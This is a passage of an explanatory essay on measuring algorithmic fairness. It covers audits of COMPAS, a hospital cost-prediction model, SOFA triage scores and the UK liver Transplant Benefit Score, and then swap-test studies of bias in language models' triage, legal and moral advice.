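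Reporting several measures takes little work, and it would have shown readers in 2016 that both sides' figures were correct. But a proposed measure doesn't necessarily express a form of fairness, and Long's argument, if it works, is a reason to drop one. Training a model on all the measures at once also requires choosing how much weight to give each, or how far the model may fall short on each. Those are value choices, like deciding how bad a false alarm is.

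### Passing every measure and predicting the wrong thing

All these measures compare predictions with the target variable, so none can reveal that the target is the wrong one. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a system that learns from arrests when one group is much more likely than another to be arrested for the same crime.

A system that predicts arrests perfectly can pass every test and still miss a larger share of the people who reoffend in one group than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two groups of 1,000 people each. In group 1, 250 people reoffend and the police arrest 200 of them. In group 2, 400 people reoffend and the police arrest 200. The system would flag the 200 people arrested in each group. Measured against arrests, it would be calibrated, have no false positives or false negatives, and flag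 the same share of both groups. But it would miss 20 per cent of the people who reoffend in group 1 and 50 per cent in group 2. An auditor who had only the arrest records could not detect this difference.

Better records would fix that system, but people would still have to decide what it should predict. A hospital could forecast five-year survival perfectly and satisfy every measure of fairness for men and women and for every ethnic group, and critics could still object that it should have counted whole lifetimes.

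Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias build in the interests of the decision maker, such as profit, because they define bias as a departure from what would serve those interests best. He would rather have researchers study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. Welfare is closer to what most people care about, but when a system makes some people better off and others worse off, a researcher still has to choose how to compare the outcomes, such as by total welfare or by maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off.

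## Audits of systems in use: sentencing, health care and transplants

Most outside audits begin by matching a system's scores to records of who was later arrested, fell ill or died. The auditor then compares groups on measures such as the false positive rate. If she finds a gap, she looks for its cause, for example by retraining the system on a different target variable, leaving out one of its inputs, or feeding in invented patients and watching how the score changes. She can often do this without seeing the developer's code, but she needs the records, which courts and hospitals do not always release.

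The best-known audits date from 2016 to 2021 and concern statistical scores rather than language models. The longest-running case is the UK's Transplant Benefit Score. Critics and defenders have examined it since before its launch, and NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, is now preparing to change it.

### COMPAS and the choice of measure

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the American company Northpointe, later renamed equivant, sold to courts and prisons. It uses 137 questions, none about race, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and gives a score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked public records to see who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Angwin, Larson and colleagues published the results in *Machine Bias* (2016).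 They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Charged with a new offence | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
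| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. The journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. When they compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later offending, black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score.

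Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that the relevant measure was in the last row of the table, which shows how often people with high scores reoffend. A judge who sees a high score does not know whether the defendant will reoffend, so she needs to know this rate, and it was nearly the same for both groups. Northpointe attributed the gap in error rates to the difference in base rates, and the incompatibility results published soon afterwards showed that such a gap is usually unavoidable when base rates differ.

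ProPublica made one real mistake, which Barenstein described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The journalists dropped people they could not follow for two full years, unless those people had already reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are too high. The mistake made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, and correcting it does not resolve the argument between the two sides.

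That argument is about whose question the audit should answer. A defendant who was never going to reoffend wants to know how often the system flags people like him, while a judge wants to know how often a flag is right. Court records supply both figures but cannot determine which group of people is owed equal treatment. Both sides also accepted that a new charge is a good enough sign of a new crime and that a score of 5 is the right cutoff. Narayanan and colleagues think a deeper question than bias is whether a court may deny people their freedom for something they might do, especially when the prediction is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

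Tim Brennan, who helped to design COMPAS, testified that he had not meant it for sentencing. He was speaking in the case of Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had agreed to recommend a year in a county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high scores and gave him two years in state prison, which he cut to 18 months after hearing Brennan. In *State v. Loomis*, decided two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS at sentencing. It ruled that the score may not determine the sentence, and that reports must warn judges of studies suggesting that such scores may classify a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk. The court did not choose between the two measures. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

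### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 per cent of scores for the extra help.

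At that cut-off, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The share of black patients on the list rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

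The software did not use race. It was built to predict how much each patient would cost the insurer, and it did this about equally well for black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only its predictions would have found nothing wrong. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They may have found it harder to reach a clinic, had less reason to trust doctors, or received different treatment when they got there. Because less money was spent on them, the software ranked them as healthier than they were.

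To confirm the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same records and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Cost is an understandable target because sick people usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and a programme meant to save money might want to find expensive patients. Optum, which sold the software, said that its model predicted cost well, as designed, and that hospitals should combine it with other information. Optum also repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients together had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted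 health as well as cost, and this version cut the excess by 84 per cent.

Narayanan and colleagues call the study a classic example of a badly chosen target. The example is persuasive because hardly anyone would defend cost as a measure of sickness after seeing the figures. The replacement, a count of chronic conditions, is more debatable. It gives asthma the same weight as heart failure, and the sickest patients are not necessarily those an extra nurse can help most. A hospital still has to decide whether its programme is for the patients in greatest need or those who would benefit most. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, later turned the method into general advice. It tells organisations to write down what they would ideally like to predict and compare it with what their software does predict.

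### Crisis triage scores

In 2020 American states revised their plans for rationing intensive care in case the pandemic left hospitals short of ventilators. Many plans ranked patients by the SOFA score, which gives up to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems. Doctors had designed the score to describe how ill a patient was, but the plans used it to predict who would die in hospital and gave priority to likely survivors.

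Ashana, Anesi and colleagues tested those predictions in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), using the records of more than 113,000 patients at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulated shortage, the score wrongly kept 9.4 per cent of all black patients out of the highest priority group. This was partly because SOFA uses creatinine, a waste product, to measure kidney function. Creatinine levels are higher on average in black patients, who therefore lose priority even when their chances of survival are good. Leaving creatinine out made the predictions more even between the two groups.

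SOFA failed in a different way from the cost model. The state plans were meant to predict death in hospital, but the score predicted it badly for one group. People with very different views about rationing could agree that this needed fixing. Even with a perfect forecast, though, patients with serious existing illnesses would get the lowest priority, and in the United States poor people have more of those illnesses. The people who write the plans have to decide whether saving the most lives justifies that result. SOFA-2, a revised score published in 2025, still counts creatinine.

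### How the Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients

The UK's liver score raises both kinds of problem, a doubtful target and doubtful predictions. Its development began in November 2013, when a working group started to compare ways of offering livers to adults. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. The system that does best on one of these measures may not do best on the other.

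The British Liver Trust, a charity, tells patients that deciding who gets a liver means choosing between three goals. A scheme based on *need* gives livers to the sickest, so fewer people die waiting, though the sickest may not live as long afterwards. A scheme based on *utility* picks whoever would live longest with the liver, and so tends to pass over the sickest. A scheme based on *benefit* picks whoever would gain the most days of life from a transplant. The charity says all three goals matter, but "they would each pick a different person."

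The working group recommended offering livers by benefit in November 2014. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the statisticians behind the score compared the options. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Using past patients whose data had not gone into the models, they simulated who would have received each liver under either model alone and under the two combined. They judged the results by deaths on the list and years of life, and chose the combination.

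When a liver becomes available from an adult donor after brain death, the allocation works roughly like this:

1. Patients in immediate danger, some children, and people who need several organs get the first offers.
2. If none of them takes the liver, a computer chooses at random between two lists. It picks the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks a list of patients with less common problems, known as variant syndromes, who are ranked by how long they have waited.
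3. For everyone on the larger list whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's, the computer predicts how long the patient would survive with this liver and how long without a transplant.
4. It subtracts the second figure from the first. The patient with the biggest difference gets the offer, and if the surgeons decline, it goes to the next patient.

The current policy lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that feed into the score. It leaves out waiting time because research found that it did not help meet any of the three goals. The random draw in step 2 reflects a different idea of fairness, reserving a tenth of these livers for patients with variant syndromes, whatever their expected benefit, because these patients make up about a tenth of new registrations.

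The score also decides fewer transplants than its critics sometimes imply. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the local transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient themselves. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers March 2018 to September 2025, 2,389 livers went to patients whom the score had named, out of 6,623 transplants from deceased donors. (The smaller figure leaves out the first months of the pandemic, when centres chose for themselves.)

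### The five-year limit

Both predictions stop at five years because the developers lacked longer follow-up data. A patient certain to live for decades after a transplant gets the same figure, 1,826 days, as one certain to live for exactly five years.

The five-year limit means that predicted survival with a transplant hardly varies between patients. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 83 per cent of adults who have a planned first transplant are alive five years later. Those patients alone bring the average to more than 1,500 of a possible 1,826 days, even if everyone else dies during surgery. Any group that does about as well as the average must therefore fall within that range. As a result, a patient's rank depends mostly on predicted survival without a transplant, so the score mostly measures need, although it is meant to measure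 benefit. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because the main reason for replacing the old system was to take survival after a transplant into account.

The patient group that asked in 2015 for youth to count for more also warned about the five-year limit, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that capping survival at five years "diminishes the benefits for younger patients" by ignoring everything they would gain later. It added that children and very small adults had their own route to a liver, while other young adults would have to compete with everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues could not tell why the warning did not lead to a change, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect would be. In their 2024 paper, the developers list the limit as a weakness but still do not mention its effect on young patients.

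### Why cancer seemed to lengthen life

For the first three years of the scheme, patients with liver cancer rarely got livers under the score. This fault was unrelated to the limit and was the first to lead to a correction. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), reported that these patients were 1.58 times as likely as those with liver disease alone to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting.

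To find out why, Attia and colleagues took simulated patients with chronic liver disease, added a cancer to each and recalculated the score. The patients' chances of an offer fell. The model predicted that someone with a small tumour would survive about twice as long without a transplant as the same person with no tumour, and even a large tumour lengthened predicted survival by about half.

Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to fitting separate models to patients with and without cancer. Doctors often put cancer patients on the list because of the tumour, while their livers still work fairly well. These patients may survive longer than others on the list, but that does not mean getting cancer would help a patient whose liver is already failing. They compare the mistake to that of an older model, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients did do better in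 the data, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article cites a defence of the score in *The Lancet*, in which Raj and colleagues replied that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify making some cancer patients wait, but not using a formula that predicts a better outlook for a patient with a tumour than for an otherwise identical patient without one.

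NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022. In a joint statement in April 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient organisations asked whether the change had worked. The review's quarterly monitoring figures allow a rough answer. Averaging them, weighted by the number of patients, gives the share of liver cancer patients who had a transplant within a year of joining the list.

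| Joined the list in | Liver cancer patients | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | about 77% | 71% |
| 2018/19 (first year of the scheme) | about 80% | 74% |
| 2020/21 | about 55% | 61% |
| 2023/24 (after the correction) | about 69% | 61% |

Cancer patients are again more likely than average to get a transplant, although their rate was already recovering before October 2022, and the pandemic distorts the figures for 2020/21. Surprisingly, they did very well in the first year, when the score almost never chose them, presumably because doctors gave them livers that the score did not control. Someone who audited only the score would have expected very poor results for them that year, and the transplant rates alone would not have revealed the fault in the formula.

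### Age

The five researchers who wrote the cancer letter then published a study of age with four others in 2024. They used the records of 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023 and who were ill enough to join the waiting list. They filled in the remaining inputs with realistic synthetic data and calculated each patient's score.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
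|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD, the score the UK used before 2018, uses a few blood tests to measure how badly the liver is failing. The two groups were equally ill by that measure, and two foreign severity scores gave the same result. But the older group's Transplant Benefit Score was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, and it is the older patients who are predicted to live longer. That would be very unlikely if the model counted survival beyond five years.

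Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The American and continental European schemes did not rank patients by age in this way.

Waiting times moved in the same direction. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in August 2023 that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The gap had since roughly quadrupled to 156 days, although the headline suggests that the wait itself had quadrupled. The patients interviewed included Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been on the list for two years. Narayanan and colleagues recount that she discovered by accident that the score existed, and learned how it treated people her age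 from an online calculator built by one of the Edinburgh researchers and his team. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

Critics of the score make two complaints about age. The first, which better data could settle, is that the predictions may be wrong. The researchers warn that the waiting-list data are biased and the follow-up short. For example, patients leave the data when they get a transplant, and doctors do not choose those patients at random, so the people who remain may be a poor guide to how long the others would have lived without a transplant.

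The other complaint is that the score ignores later years, even if its predictions are right. A longer horizon would help, but perhaps less than its supporters expect. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares the average survival of patients who did and did not have a transplant. The gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years from 70 onwards. The youngest adults gained less than people in their fifties and sixties because they lived longer without a transplant. These averages also have a cut-off, though a later one than the score's, and the two groups differed in more than their treatment. Still, they suggest that a modest extension might shift priority towards the middle-aged rather than people in their twenties. Only a horizon close to a whole lifetime would clearly favour the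 youngest.

### Whether fewer people die waiting

The main defence of the score is that it saves lives. Allen and colleagues report that in its first two years deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, while patients survived just as well after their transplants. When the BBC asked about younger patients, Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, said the service had to prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need". Her argument appeals to need, though the scheme officially aims at benefit.

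The ninety-month review lets readers check the claim over a longer period. The table covers adults on the non-emergency list. The scheme started in March 2018.

| Joined the list in | Transplanted within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
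| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

The developers were right about the first two years. Deaths and removals within a year fell from about 11 per cent to between 6 and 8. They rose to 12 per cent in the first year of the pandemic and have since settled slightly below the old level. Early deaths show a clearer improvement. Before the scheme, 5 or 6 per cent of patients died or became too ill within three months, and since the pandemic it has been 3 or 4 per cent. (For six months, the text of the review gives 8 per cent for 2024/25, but its own table shows 51 patients out of 933, which is 5 per cent.)

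The advantage over two years has almost gone. The figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme, 9 per cent for patients who joined in its first two years, and 12 to 13 per cent for the most recent groups. This is partly because livers have become harder to get. The British Liver Trust (2023) said that the number of adults waiting had grown by half since 2019/20. Fewer patients got a transplant within a year than in 2016/17, yet fewer died, which is some evidence that the current system is better at finding the patients who cannot wait.

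It is weaker evidence for the score itself. Before March 2018, livers went to regional centres, which chose among their own patients. The new scheme introduced the score and national sharing on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects by comparing the years before and after. A national scheme that ranked patients by UKELD might have prevented as many deaths, or more. NHS Blood and Transplant could compare the two rankings in a simulation, but it would rely on the same disputed predictions of survival without a transplant.

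The Edinburgh researchers concluded that deaths on the list cannot capture everything a transplant is for. A 39-year-old quoted in the patient organisations' statement waited more than three years, was too ill to work by the second year, and described the time as existing, not living. In the table, this patient would count as "still waiting after a year" and eventually as a success. A quarter of patients now wait longer than a year, compared with 14 to 19 per cent before the scheme, and those who wait longest tend to be younger patients whom the score rates as safe.

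Routine monitoring catches faults that nobody would defend. In September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the list of named offers and took eight days to remove. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, after its monitoring committee discussed that input. Disputes over age are harder to fix this way. As Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC, any change that favours one group of patients will put another at a disadvantage.

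### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant spent much of 2025 reviewing the scheme, including its goals. It presented draft recommendations to patients and charities at two online meetings in September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties, describes the main ones:

- The score should be based on need, and should measure need by quality of life and further clinical signs as well as UKELD.
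- The scheme should no longer use age as an "unadjusted variable".
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.
- Cancer patients and those with variant syndromes should join a single system, with extra points for some diagnoses.
- The calculation should be simpler, and patients and doctors should have a tool to work out a score for themselves.

The charity supported all of these, but noted that doctors do not yet have a validated way to measure quality of life in people waiting for a liver. It was also worried about delay, because some changes to the present scheme had still not happened more than five years after advisers agreed on them.

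The review is complete and recommended replacing the scheme. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that work was moving on to implementing the replacement, under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe was one of the researchers who exposed the cancer fault and the effect of age. Doug Thorburn, whom Manas thanked for his work on the review, co-wrote the developers' 2024 defence of the score. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

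The change from benefit to need may be smaller than it sounds, since the present score already mostly measures need. How the new scheme measures need matters much more. The older and younger patients in Edinburgh were equally needy by UKELD, but the older ones were more than three times as urgent by predicted survival without a transplant. Both are reasonable measures of who is sickest, and the biggest difference between them is whether a patient's age counts as evidence.

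If older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, a scheme that ignores age will let more of them die waiting. Statisticians can estimate how many by following patients for longer and correcting for those who leave the list. They can also work out how much sooner patients like Sarah Meredith would get their livers. But Rowe and Mumford cannot determine from either figure how many extra deaths among people in their sixties, if any, would be acceptable in exchange for giving people in their thirties a better chance.

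## Controlled tests: changing one detail of a case and watching the advice

Attia and colleagues found the cancer fault in the liver score by adding a tumour to each simulated patient and recalculating. That was a *swap test*, which changes only one detail of a case and checks whether the advice changes. Researchers now use swap tests widely to look for bias in language models, partly because they need only two versions of a question, while other tests need data on what happened afterwards. To work out a false positive rate, for example, an auditor has to know who later reoffended or died. If someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister, no later event will show that its advice was right.

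### How a swap test works

Most researchers go through roughly these steps:

1. Collect a set of cases, such as notes on emergency patients.
2. Write two or more versions of each case that differ in one attribute, such as the patient's sex.
3. Put each version to the model in a fresh conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next.
4. Ask some of the questions again without changing anything. Language models choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently.
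5. Count how often the advice differs between versions, and in which direction.

If a model changes its advice in 10 per cent of swapped pairs and also in 10 per cent of exact repeats, the swap probably made no difference. The direction of the changes also matters. If half of them favour women and half favour men, the model is unreliable but not biased towards either sex.

The test checks for impartiality in Gert's sense, with respect to one attribute at a time. It is also a partial check of what economists call anonymity. A system can easily pass for the wrong reasons. A triage system that gave every patient the same priority would pass every swap, and all four rules for allocating the liver would pass if the tester swapped only the patients' names.

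### Emergency triage

The largest medical study of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. As Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* explains, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. They presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and kept the medical facts the same. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

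The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups, according to the review, or six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated, according to the original paper's abstract. The difference is large and hard to defend under either comparison. Some other results are harder to judge, because the test shows that a patient's housing changed the advice but not whether the change harmed him. A homeless patient whom a model sends to urgent care may be seen sooner, or may have an invasive procedure he did not need.

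Researchers have since repeated the exercise on newer models. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used the records of adults who came to a Boston emergency department. The hospital had removed the patients' real names, so the researchers invented first names for them. They then made a second version of 9,346 cases with the other sex and a new name. Five models rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately to 5 for those who probably need no tests or treatment.

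The models changed the rating in between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of pairs. Random variation explains little of this for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed its rating in 11.7 per cent of swapped pairs but only 0.4 per cent of exact repeats. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, and for Gemini the ratio was 1.34. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 showed little preference for either sex. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating most often, but it gave the less urgent rating to the man only slightly more often than to the woman, so most of its changes cannot reflect a steady preference for one sex.

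Testers can change a patient's sex by changing only the word "male" or by also changing the name, such as "James" to "Emily", and they may reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which they do. When Young and Matthews changed the stated sex but kept the name, Gemini's slant against women disappeared, while DeepSeek still gave women the less urgent rating 1.57 times as often. Names can also suggest age or class, even when researchers match them for race, as Young and Matthews did.

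The study also found that DeepSeek's ratings were almost equally well calibrated for men and women when checked against who was later admitted to hospital, so an auditor who relied on calibration would have missed the slant. Asking the models to reason step by step, which many people expect to reduce bias, made four of the five change their ratings more often and made all five agree less with nurses' ratings.

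*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The researchers added one sentence to each of 352 records of children's emergency visits, for example that the family needed an interpreter or had no insurance. Larger models and models trained on medical text did not consistently change their triage ratings less often than others. A small model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed its rating least often, 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent before that training. None of the models in these two studies was among the strongest available in 2026, so the results may not hold for the best current systems.

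### Which details may count

Whoever runs a swap test must first decide which details should make no difference. Aljohani and colleagues wrote their decision into the models' instructions as a list of "invalid determinants". The list includes race, language, insurance and housing, but also psychiatric history, a recent hospital stay and concerns about safety at home.

Few people would defend rating a child as less urgent because of her race, but a nurse who learns that a child with an unexplained bruise may be in danger at home has a good reason to see her sooner. The instructions let a model use such facts when they directly change the clinical urgency stated in the case notes, and the researchers warn that not every change of rating means the same thing. But counting the changes cannot distinguish prejudice against a family from concern for a child. The researchers also tested arrival by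 ambulance, which is not on their list, perhaps because it is plausible evidence that a patient is seriously ill.

Even a patient's sex can be medical evidence. Young and Matthews left obstetric patients and a few other sex-linked cases out of their comparison, because conditions such as a difficult pregnancy occur in only one sex. They also cite research which found that women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age. If part of that gap comes from biology and not from worse care, a model might save lives by rating young women's heart attacks as more urgent than young men's, even though it would fail the swap test.

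Age is the hardest detail to test. A doctor should worry more about chest pain in a patient of 75 than in one of 25, because it is more likely to be a heart attack, so a test that required the same rating for both would penalize good medicine. But a model could also treat the older patient's survival as less important because she has fewer years left to lose. Swapping the ages shows only the combined effect of these two uses of age. Since they push the rating in opposite directions, they could cancel out and leave it unchanged.

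Removing the detail from the case does not settle the matter either. In one experiment, Young and Matthews withheld patients' names, ages and sexes from the models. Gemini then changed its rating in only 0.5 per cent of pairs, as expected when the two versions were almost identical. Its agreement with the nurses' ratings fell by only a little over 2 per cent, but an average over thousands of patients can hide a few for whom age was the vital clue. Nurses' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because studies of emergency departments have found that nurses sometimes underrate women too.

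### Judging wrongdoers

Researchers have also used swap tests on questions of guilt and blame. The best-known legal example is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed language models a short text by a defendant in an imaginary trial. The text was unrelated to the crime and written in either African American English or standard American English. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, convicted about 69 per cent of the defendants who used African American English and 62 per cent of the others. In murder cases, where the choice was between death and life in prison, they sentenced about 28 per cent of the first group to death and 23 per cent of the second. The prompts never mentioned race, so a test that only swapped the words "black" and "white" could have missed the difference.

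GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 matched cases, tests whether models judge men and women by the same standard for the same misconduct. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories of misconduct without mentioning anyone's sex, and had other models check the stories for hints of it. The researchers then turned each story into two requests for advice from the wrongdoer. In one story, someone who keeps bees with a partner has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, has told the partner to trust their vision, and asks whether that was reasonable. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, while the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

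Ten models answered, and one of them, Gemini-3-Pro, also graded all the answers. These figures are averages of the published results across the ten models. Severity is rated from 1 to 5.

| | Relationship cases: man | Relationship cases: woman | Public cases: man | Public cases: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning words per answer | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Share of the answer that shows empathy for the wrongdoer | 12% | 21% | 17% | 21% |
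| Severity of the behaviour | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Wrongdoer gets all the blame | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |

The gap in blame is in the same direction in all ten models, though its size in relationship cases ranges from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi-2.5 to 37 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. The gap does not seem to depend on the grader. Replacing the grading model changed the direction of only 2.5 per cent of the gaps, and volunteers who did not know the wrongdoer's sex mostly agreed with the grader's comparisons. In a separate test of Qwen models, larger models tended to show wider gaps.

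Si and colleagues conclude that models are harsher towards men. The same figures could also result from models protecting women, either by excusing those who behave badly or by siding with those who are treated badly. In the relationship cases, changing the wrongdoer's sex also changes the victim's, because the two are always a man and a woman. In the public cases, such as a colleague stealing credit for someone's work, the other person's sex is never stated.

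Comparing the two sets somewhat supports the idea that models side with female victims. Women receive about the same blame and empathy in both sets, while men receive more blame and less empathy in the relationship cases, where their victims are women. But the stories also differ between the sets, and protectiveness towards victims cannot be the whole explanation because a gap between men and women remains in the public cases. Researchers could learn more by adding two versions of each relationship case, one with same-sex partners and one that doesn't mention anyone's sex. The second would show whether models treat men worse than a person of unspecified sex or treat women better.

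A violent man is usually more dangerous to his partner than a violent woman, which could justify rating his violence as more severe. Consistent with this, the severity gap is widest for minor violence, at 0.49 points. But it is still 0.39 points for controlling a partner's money, where physical strength matters much less, and the gap in full blame is smallest for violence.

Even with a clear explanation of the gap, a developer would not know how to close it. She could make the model gentler with men, sterner with women, or a little of both, and it would pass the test in each case. The best choice depends on how much blame people deserve for treating a partner badly.

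### Existing plans and new ones

A tester can also keep the people in the case the same and change how the question describes the options. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. People tend to prefer doing nothing to acting, and the models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models' answers also depended on whether an option counted as "yes" or "no", a pattern the researchers did not find in people.

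In 2026 Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, of the University of Waterloo, published a related test in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas that set climate benefits against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and described each plan once as new and once as already in place. That made 4,800 questions for each of six chatbots.

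In one pair of cases, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot answers no. When the pause is already the rule and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it. Overall, the chatbots backed a plan about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2 per cent of the variation, and two newer models behaved the same way.

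Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a rule takes effort and people may have made plans that depend on it. Part of the gap could also come from the way models respond to yes-or-no questions. In the turbine example, a model that tends to answer "no" would reject both the new rule and its repeal, leaving things as they were. But an adviser who cares only about birds and emissions has no reason to change her advice between the two versions, and a user who asks only one version will not find out that the other would have produced the opposite advice.

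The test concerns the baseline, as in Raz's example of a country that sells grain to one side in a war. It does not test favouritism between people, since no one's identity changes. However, the researchers found no strong sign of the effect in advice about recipes or home heating. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes said that favouring the status quo might be good elsewhere, for example with proven medical advice, but not for the climate. Whether the tendency is a fault therefore depends on how good the existing situation is, which the swap cannot measure.

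### Even-handedness in politics

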